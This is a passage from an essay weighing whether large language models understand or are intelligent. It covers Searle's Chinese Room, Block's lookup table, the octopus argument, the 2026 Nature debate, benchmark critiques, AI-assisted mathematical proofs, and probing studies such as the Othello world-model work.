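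Searle's room also gives a misleading impression of scale. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each. A man doing one operation per second nonstop would need about 26,000 years per token, or about half a million years for a twenty-token answer. Searle could fairly reply that speed makes no difference to the logic. But his second premise is persuasive because it seems obvious that there is no understanding in the room, and nobody has experience of rule-following on this scale to base that impression on.

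Another answer is the robot reply, which puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects it with causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of causal links between them. The room has no such links to hamburgers, but a robot that cooks them would. Searle points out that anyone who argues this way has already conceded that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also thinks the robot's body wouldn't add any understanding, because the camera's signals would reach the man as more meaningless symbols, and he would move the robot's arms without knowing it.

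Here again Searle judges what the system understands by what the man understands. On a causal theory, the connection between symbol and hamburger is what counts, and no component has to know about it, just as a neuron in the visual part of the brain doesn't know that there are eyes.

The hardest case for Searle is a program that simulates every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes, has the man open and close the valves, and finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. Yet the speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron does. Searle answers that neurons have the causal powers needed for understanding and pipes don't, but he leaves it to science to discover what those powers are.

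### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also argued that people confuse simulating a thing with producing it. He saw no reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to produce real understanding, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

The usual reply is that simulating some activities amounts to doing them. A machine that simulates adding 34,957 and 70,764 and gets 105,721 has added them, and a program that simulates a chess player can win a real game.

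People who agree with Searle can deny that a computer even does arithmetic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view Searle called weak AI holds that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. The digits stand for a number only to the person who reads them. But that person can still use them to pay a bill, and nobody disputes that the total is right.

Whether the comparison with a storm works therefore depends on what the machine is supposed to have. If intelligence is the ability to find good solutions, it is like the sum, and a good enough simulation of it is intelligence. Consciousness might be more like rain, if it depends on what brains are made of. Understanding is harder to place because people disagree about whether it requires consciousness. Searle links the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that those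 who reject the link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

The Chinese Room is mainly an argument about meaning. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he is right that the symbols mean nothing to the room, it would still be intelligent in the sense of solving problems well.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a more direct objection to Turing's view of intelligence. He imagined a machine in which programmers had stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but it only looks things up, and any intelligence in its answers belongs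 to the programmers. So intelligence can't simply be the capacity to hold a sensible conversation, because it also matters how the machine arrives at what it says.

Turing had considered a simple version of this trick, in which a machine plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He expected sustained questioning to expose it. Block's machine also plays back recorded answers, but it has one for every question.

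Nobody could build it. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 100 tokens, about 75 English words, is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

Most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish, but ten sensible choices for each token would still leave 10¹⁰⁰ strings, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The machine needs only one good reply to anything the judge might type, so if the judge writes half of the tokens, the number falls to 10⁵⁰. That is roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, for a conversation shorter than most of Jones and Bergen's games. A table limited to sensible strings would also have no answer for a judge who typed nonsense on purpose, which was one of the better ways to catch an LLM.

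Maudlin raises the lookup table again in his comment on Daily Nous, and he thinks its size doesn't matter. If an unintelligent system could *in principle* give all the right answers, then intelligence is not the same thing as giving the right answers. This argument works as an objection to defining intelligence that way.

Block's machine is a much weaker objection to treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. A judge who wants to know whether a particular machine is intelligent needs to consider only machines that could exist, and Block's could not. LLaMa has about 4 × 10¹¹ weights, far too few to store a reply to everything a judge might say, so it has to work out most of its replies. It may have memorised some passages, but the claim that an LLM is a "massive look-up table", which *Against LLM Reductionism* opposes, can't be literally true.

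Maudlin adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question at issue. The numbers do establish that an LLM has some compact procedure for producing replies. Whether that procedure should be called intelligent depends on what it is and how far it extends to new problems.

### The octopus and the dictionary

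Searle wrote about programs whose rules people had written by hand. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about systems that learn from text.

Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus praises it and still passes as the islander. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

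Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Because a text contains only the words, they conclude that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn what the words mean.

The octopus faces a version of the symbol-grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so a learner who doesn't already know some language never finds out what the symbols refer to. People avoid this problem because they connect some words directly to what they see, touch and do.

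The octopus story contains a prediction as well as a definition, and the prediction has held up badly. The octopus had heard only two people chatting. An LLM was trained on a large share of everything people have written, including plenty about bears and sticks, and will give the islander sensible advice. Defenders of the story can answer that the advice has meaning only because she reads meaning into it. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026) uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across the sand happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Rapaport compares an LLM to the ant, and the person who reads its text to the observer who sees Churchill.

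But an ant draws Churchill once, by luck, whereas an LLM gives usable advice on thousands of subjects. Luck can't explain that consistency, but the text the LLM learned from partly does. People wrote that text while dealing with real bears and sticks, so its patterns carry information about those things. Someone could still say that this isn't meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but that would no longer give us a reason to expect the system to fail at any particular task.

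The premise that LLMs learn from text alone is also outdated. A reader on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points out that leading models also process images, and many can handle sound. Brian Leiter, the law professor who hosts that discussion, raises a version of the objection that would still apply to models with more senses. He says that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written opinions and judges often have decisive reasons that they don't write down. This claim is easy to test, unlike the general one about meaning. It also suggests that the problem is what the text leaves out, which varies a lot by subject.

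### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026 the dispute moved from what machines could do in principle to what current ones have done. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current LLMs have general intelligence. Chen and Danks are philosophers, Belkin is a computer scientist, and Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments, is a linguist and computer scientist.

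They define general intelligence as ability in many areas, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with strong performance within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual person has either. Nor does it require working the way humans do, which is an accident of biology. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that the group considered. The first is holding an adequate conversation. The second is winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human has done. The group judged that the best models had reached the first two levels.

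The argument is an inference to the best explanation. When a person does well on many different kinds of problem, we explain it by saying they are intelligent, without looking inside their head. LLMs now do well on many kinds of problem, so the same explanation should hold for them. This improves on Turing's version because it doesn't depend on fooling anyone. A solution to a hard problem can be correct even if everyone knows a machine produced it.

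The group also answers several objections. LLMs make things up, but the group replies that people have false memories. LLMs have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. LLMs don't set their own goals, but an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. Readers at Daily Nous thought some of these answers were too hasty. They pointed out that Hawking did have a body and had spent his early life moving around in the world. One reader, Daniel Story, noticed that the article starts from a definition based on the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then treats it as bias when critics count tasks that involve controlling a body.

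*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply published in *Nature*, disputes the inference from behaviour to intelligence. Vannacci objects that the argument treats people and LLMs as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so we have no rival to the explanation that people are intelligent. But engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token. Vannacci argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, without adding intelligence. To establish general intelligence, Vannacci would want evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

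Searle made the same argument earlier. He agreed that anyone would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person, but only until they learned that it was running a program.

Vannacci's standard would exclude any physical system whose behaviour could be fully explained by a mechanism. If neuroscientists one day find the mechanism that produces all human behaviour, people will turn out not to be intelligent by this standard. This suggests that explaining behaviour by a mechanism doesn't rule out explaining it by intelligence. Rapaport compares saying that an LLM predicts the next word to saying that he is firing neurons when he writes an essay, which is true but doesn't mean he isn't writing one.

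Because of the black-box problem, describing a model as doing "next-token prediction" also doesn't explain the steps it takes to get from a geometry problem to a correct proof. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci grants that the steps are hard to retrace, but that concession weakens the argument considerably, because a mechanism that nobody can describe in detail is not yet much of an explanation.

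Still, part of the asymmetry holds. Developers trained these models on human writing, which easily explains why they can talk movingly about grief even if they have never felt it. It explains much less well how a model solves a problem that nobody has solved in writing. The critic Eryk Salvaggio makes nearly the same distinction in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026). He calls it circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then accept those signs as proof. But he allows that code either runs or doesn't, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can.

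Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the long-standing LLM critic Marcus also responded, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a short piece in *Nature*. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, LLMs and people often reached the same verdicts on how reliable news sources were. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

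Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone gives no insight into the process behind it. Their own example suggests a milder conclusion, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour, namely how the models handled uncertainty. A narrow test can hide a difference that a wider one reveals, which is a better reason to distrust five minutes of small talk than to distrust performance in general. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's solutions to mathematical problems as mostly recombinations of known techniques. Models have since solved far harder problems, so that part of their case is now less convincing.

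The question may be badly put. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article, objects that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, in patterns unlike any person's. If they are right, a system's intelligence has to be judged area by area, because there is no single point at which it becomes "as intelligent as a human".

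### Does it matter what intelligence really is?

Rapaport would set much of this argument aside, because he thinks what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take an LLM to be intelligent. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking contest. The chef whose dishes the judges like best wins, and there is no independent standard of cooking to appeal to. Intelligence has no independent standard either, apart from a vague comparison with people. The judge in a Turing test responds only to the output, so we learn at least as much about the judge as about the machine from the verdict.

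He illustrates this with the chatbot ELIZA. A user pretending to be Hamlet got mostly canned replies. Then the program repeated an earlier remark that happened to fit what the user had just typed, and the user came up with a new insight into the play in response.

Rapaport distinguishes two sorts of judge. Credulous judges have an ordinary conversation and accept what they are told, as people do when they take the AI summary above their search results at face value. Incredulous judges are experts who probe for weaknesses and have a list of features they expect intelligence to have. He thinks LLMs have passed with credulous judges but mostly not with incredulous ones. His own list has 18 items, including caring about truth, having beliefs and revising them for reasons, and acting without a prompt. He expects the list to become outdated, and some of it already has. For example, he writes that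 LLMs can't check their progress through a plan, which agents now do routinely.

This argument holds up well as a claim about how people will treat machines. If people can't tell an LLM's answers from an expert's, they will rely on them in the same way, whatever philosophers decide about meaning or consciousness. But Rapaport can't rely only on how people take the output, because he also wants to say that credulous judges are making a mistake. When he searched for the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary described Grier as an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. Rapaport was rather impressed until he checked and found that the actor and the professor were different people.

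## What do the models' errors and discoveries show?

Google's summary merged two men called David Alan Grier into one, and such mistakes are evidence about how a model produces text. If LLMs only rearrange what people have written, they should fail on problems whose answers nobody has written down. They should also make mistakes that nobody who understood the subject would make, even on subjects where they pass exams. Researchers documented many such mistakes in the models of 2024 and 2025. But in 2026, models helped to solve several problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

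### Why passing an exam can prove little

A game theory exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask. That is enough to test people, because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a definition in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

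Take all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation f of the concept labels each piece x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and one interpretation, f\*, gets them all right. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that only someone with the correct interpretation could answer perfectly:

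if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

The guarantee covers only the interpretations in F. An LLM might misunderstand haikus in a way that no person does, and so answer every question in S correctly but still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that hid the lack of real ones. So exams written for people are valid tests of LLMs only if LLMs misunderstand things in the ways people do.

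The researchers tested seven LLMs for such misunderstandings, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they had more trouble using the concepts they had defined. They failed about 40% of the time when they had to write an example or edit an existing one. When they had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (the published failure rate is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1).

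In one example, GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that don't rhyme, then correctly answered that they didn't when asked about the result. A person might misunderstand the scheme or fail to find a rhyme, but it is hard to imagine someone explaining the rule, breaking it when a rhyme was easy to find, and then spotting the error at once.

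Mancoridis and colleagues also tested models for consistency by having each one produce an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgment contradicted its example in about a third of cases, compared with about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But o3-mini's grades were wrong or inconsistent about a third of the time in a broader test, where the models wrote, answered and graded their own exam questions, so the weakness may not be limited to particular models. In the same test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

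The study's biggest gap is that no people took the test. The researchers judged from examples of the failures that a person who understood the concept would not have made them. That is convincing for the rhymes, but less so for deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias, where the right answer was whatever expert behavioural scientists had chosen. Plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply, so a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues tried requiring some correct uses as well, but this made later success only modestly more predictable.

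The seven models also included Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL, and all seven date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers published their data, so anyone can repeat the test. The published rates are not evidence about the models of late 2026.

Strange mistakes can also have ordinary causes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a well-known test of whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs. A character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader has to say what she thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 could do this. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model often still answered that she believed the label. It seemed to have learned the story without learning to track beliefs. Other researchers later found that many of these errors went away when the story stated that a person can see through a transparent bag. At least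 some of the errors therefore came from missing that fact, which is a much smaller failure than having no notion of what other people believe.

### Puzzles that get longer

In the same month as the Potemkin study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which drew far more attention. They studied models that write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before an answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four kinds of puzzle that a researcher can make harder one step at a time.

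One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023 and 15 disks take 32,767. The method is the same for any number of disks, so a child who has learned it with five could in principle solve the puzzle with fifteen.

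On the easiest puzzles, versions of the models that wrote no trace did as well or better, but the trace helped on harder ones. Past a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the models approached that point, they wrote shorter traces, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple group concluded that the models had not learned general procedures for solving problems.

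Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that a complete answer to a large Tower of Hanoi can exceed a model's output limit, and that some models had stopped after writing that the full answer would be too long. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well even with 15 disks. He also noted that a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple group had counted the models' answers to these versions as failures.

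Lawsen later called his reply a joke and admitted that it had errors. He was still right about the river puzzle, but length explains only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens a move, the answer for ten disks needs roughly 10,000 tokens, and the Apple group had allowed 64,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work in short stages.

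The models of mid-2025 did lose track in long, repetitive tasks. People without pen and paper do too, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. The Apple result is better evidence of unreliable execution than of missing understanding. Engineers have since built systems around LLMs that finish far longer puzzles.

### Puzzles made to be new

The Tower of Hanoi is also a flawed test because its solution appears in thousands of textbooks. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019, avoid this problem by using puzzles made for the purpose. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. LLMs did very badly for years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 exceeded average human accuracy at the end of 2024.

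Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long argued that test scores overstate what AI systems can do. To test whether such models found the puzzles' intended rules, she and her colleagues asked models and people to state the rule as well as produce the grid (*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). When the grids came as text, the best models matched people on accuracy. But their stated rules often relied on superficial features that happened to give the right grid, and expressed the intended idea far less often than people's rules did. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated a good rule and then failed to apply it.

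Mitchell's position is therefore more moderate than the claim that LLMs only match patterns. She thinks accuracy alone can overstate a model's ability to reason abstractly, and can understate it when the tasks use images. Her view would be weaker if models stated the intended rule as often as people do and kept getting the answer right when the superficial features changed. But a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, as Zhao and colleagues found when GPT-5 explained how it had spotted AI answers.

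ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. People could finish all the games, while the leading models at the time scored below 1%. The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a model that finishes inefficiently gets little credit. Even allowing for this, the gap was very large. But the models tested are now several generations old and predate all of that year's famous results in mathematics.

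### Three problems that nobody had solved

A long-open problem in mathematics is about as new as a test can be, because nobody has written down the answer.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, an LLM first resolved a somewhat famous problem in May 2026. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with well-chosen spacing gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better: for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

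People posed the question and checked the answer, and the model produced the argument. A system that repeated the literature on this problem would have agreed with Erdős. The model may well have read about the techniques in its proof, but it could not have read anywhere that they would disprove this conjecture.

The Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old, fell in July. It concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list using polynomials, such as

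(x, y) → (x + y², y).

Another polynomial map, (x, y) → (x − y², y), undoes this map. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point, and here it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Anthropic's top model found a counterexample, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced.

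Checking the counterexample takes only algebra. One multiplies out the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and finds two different inputs that the map sends to the same output, so the map has no inverse. This shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought it highly unlikely that the model would have found the counterexample by simply trying a huge number of polynomials until one worked.

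The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula misses by about 38,000, which is well below the square root of a trillion, a million. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

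Here people did much more of the work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge spent about six weeks on the problem with Claude and had prepared for it since childhood. In his own account, included in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he set out to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

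Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. An older argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. It depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function hits zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. The new approach imitates multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed making the chain √X steps long for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge expected that proposal alone to astonish other mathematicians, and says there were tens of others like it.

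Outsiders can't check this division of labour, because Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing power he used. An earlier attempt suggests that the guidance mattered. Anthropic says it asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and got a smaller new result as an unintended by-product, but no proof.

### Is it recombination?

If the claim that LLMs recombine known text means that their output stays close to what people have already written, these three results refute it, because no one had written a proof or counterexample for the models to stay close to. Luck doesn't explain the results either. An ant could trace a portrait of Churchill by chance, but chance couldn't produce a valid proof thousands of steps long.

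A program such as Lean helped by throwing out bad attempts, but it can only reject steps that don't follow. It can't tell which valid steps lead towards a proof. Colleagues of Alpöge's, working with Claude, cut the Riemann proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. If each line had been a choice between just two valid steps, there would be 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with almost 23,000 digits. Many of them might lead to a proof, but a model that relied on repeated attempts, with no sense of direction, would still have no realistic chance of finding one.

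The claim can also mean that models combine techniques that mathematicians already knew, which may describe much of what happened in 2026. In October, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things that people "had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. But much of human mathematics also combines known ideas in new ways, so if the models are doing the same, that is a poor reason to deny that they can think.

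Some mathematicians set a higher standard called theory building, which means inventing concepts that make a whole class of problems clear. Negative numbers, for example, made it possible to subtract three from two. Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. When the proof came out, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof. His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was deep new theory rather than existing technique.

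Mathematicians have since made some progress on that question, although a machine-checked proof can still be one that people don't understand. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 15-step account of the argument by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. It reveals a surprising link between the distribution of primes and elliptic curves, a family of curves from another part of number theory. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 must be zero. By November 29, the company Axiom Math had extended the method to a wider class of functions, taking three outside results as given.

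The proof makes a surprising connection that other people can reuse, which is one of the two things Tao had asked for. It is still unclear whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics, or how much of the connection was Claude's idea and how much was Alpöge's.

### What would change the sceptics' minds?

Gary Marcus accepts the Riemann proof and calls it "truly, genuinely amazing". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) denies that AI did it alone or could have. He also stresses how much the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote in Lean over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like Lean or mathlib. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that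 didn't carry over to much else.

Some of Marcus's details were out of date within days. He called a proof of 250,000 pages inelegant, but Alpöge then admitted that he had made up that number as a joke. The written version has about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Marcus also wrote, before Rubinstein's account was widely known, that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. The comparison with Deep Blue suits Lean and mathlib better than it suits Claude, since Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general-purpose model.

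His main point doesn't depend on those details. He predicted in 2024 that methods which can verify their own results would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far they have. A discovery of similar importance in medicine, where no program can certify that an answer is right, would be strong evidence against his view. So would a proof of similar importance that a model found without an expert to steer it. OpenAI's release of 706 significant results at once in October is already some evidence against the need for steering, because an expert probably didn't spend six weeks guiding the model through each one.

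In an interview reported in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now runs the start-up AMI Labs, described an LLM as a system with a gigantic memory and capacity for retrieval that does not invent new solutions. The models' mathematical results in 2026 contradict this. More recently, in Seoul in October, he said that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict, as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

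LeCun wants to build world models instead. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as a system that predicts what state would follow from the current state of the world and an imagined action. He argues that an agent without one can't plan safely, because it can't predict what its actions will do. He also thinks text contains too little information to learn this from. By his estimate, a person reading twelve hours a day would need 400,000 years to read a typical LLM's training text, yet a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch. But much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next, so the comparison probably overstates how much more the child has to learn from.

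Two days after the Riemann proof, LeCun answered Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence was here. He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes replies that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's examples are still good evidence that the models' abilities are uneven. But they don't show that a model that finds a new proof lacks understanding of mathematics, since a person can also understand mathematics and drive badly.

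A robot that did unfamiliar housework without special training, or a car that learned to drive in a few dozen hours, would meet the challenge he set. Either would count against him only if it ran on an LLM, because success with a world model of the kind he is building would show that he was right.

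## What has been found inside the models?

LeCun assumes that LLMs don't contain a model of the world, so he wants to replace them with systems that do. An LLM's answers alone can't settle whether he is right, but researchers can also record every number it computes, change some of them in the middle of a calculation and see what happens to the answer.

### Probing and intervention

A model's layers produce numbers called activations for each token. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict one fact from these numbers. For example, to test whether a model has information about the country where a story takes place, they could collect activations from thousands of stories, label each story's activations with its country and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe is right about new stories, the activations contain information about the country.

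A successful probe can still mislead researchers. A powerful probe may compute a fact from scattered clues in the activations even if the model hasn't, so many researchers prefer a linear probe, which can only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up. The activations may also contain information that the model doesn't use.

An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different fact, let the rest of the computation run, and check whether the answer changes to match. If the model didn't use the information, changing it would make no difference. If the change only damaged the model, the answers would get worse in no particular direction. An answer that changes exactly as the researchers predicted is therefore much better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe alone can give.

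*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an intervention on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activations that appeared whenever the input referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, in various languages and in pictures. When they amplified the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what Claude writes, though such an extreme change is weaker evidence of what the pattern does in normal use.

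### A board that the model never saw

The classic study of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the training data did not include the rules or any depiction of the board.

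In new games, the model's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

The list of moves shows which squares have discs on them but not whose discs they are, because a disc can change colour many times. A probe could still read the contents of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained model. However, this probe was not linear, and linear probes did badly. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, the probe might itself have been computing the state of the board.

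Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to flip one disc on the internal board, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked just as well on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The model can't have seen a game that led to such a board, so it can't have been recalling the answers.

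*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes had failed. The model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe can't translate between the two descriptions, because the translation reverses with every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white. The researchers could also edit the internal board by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

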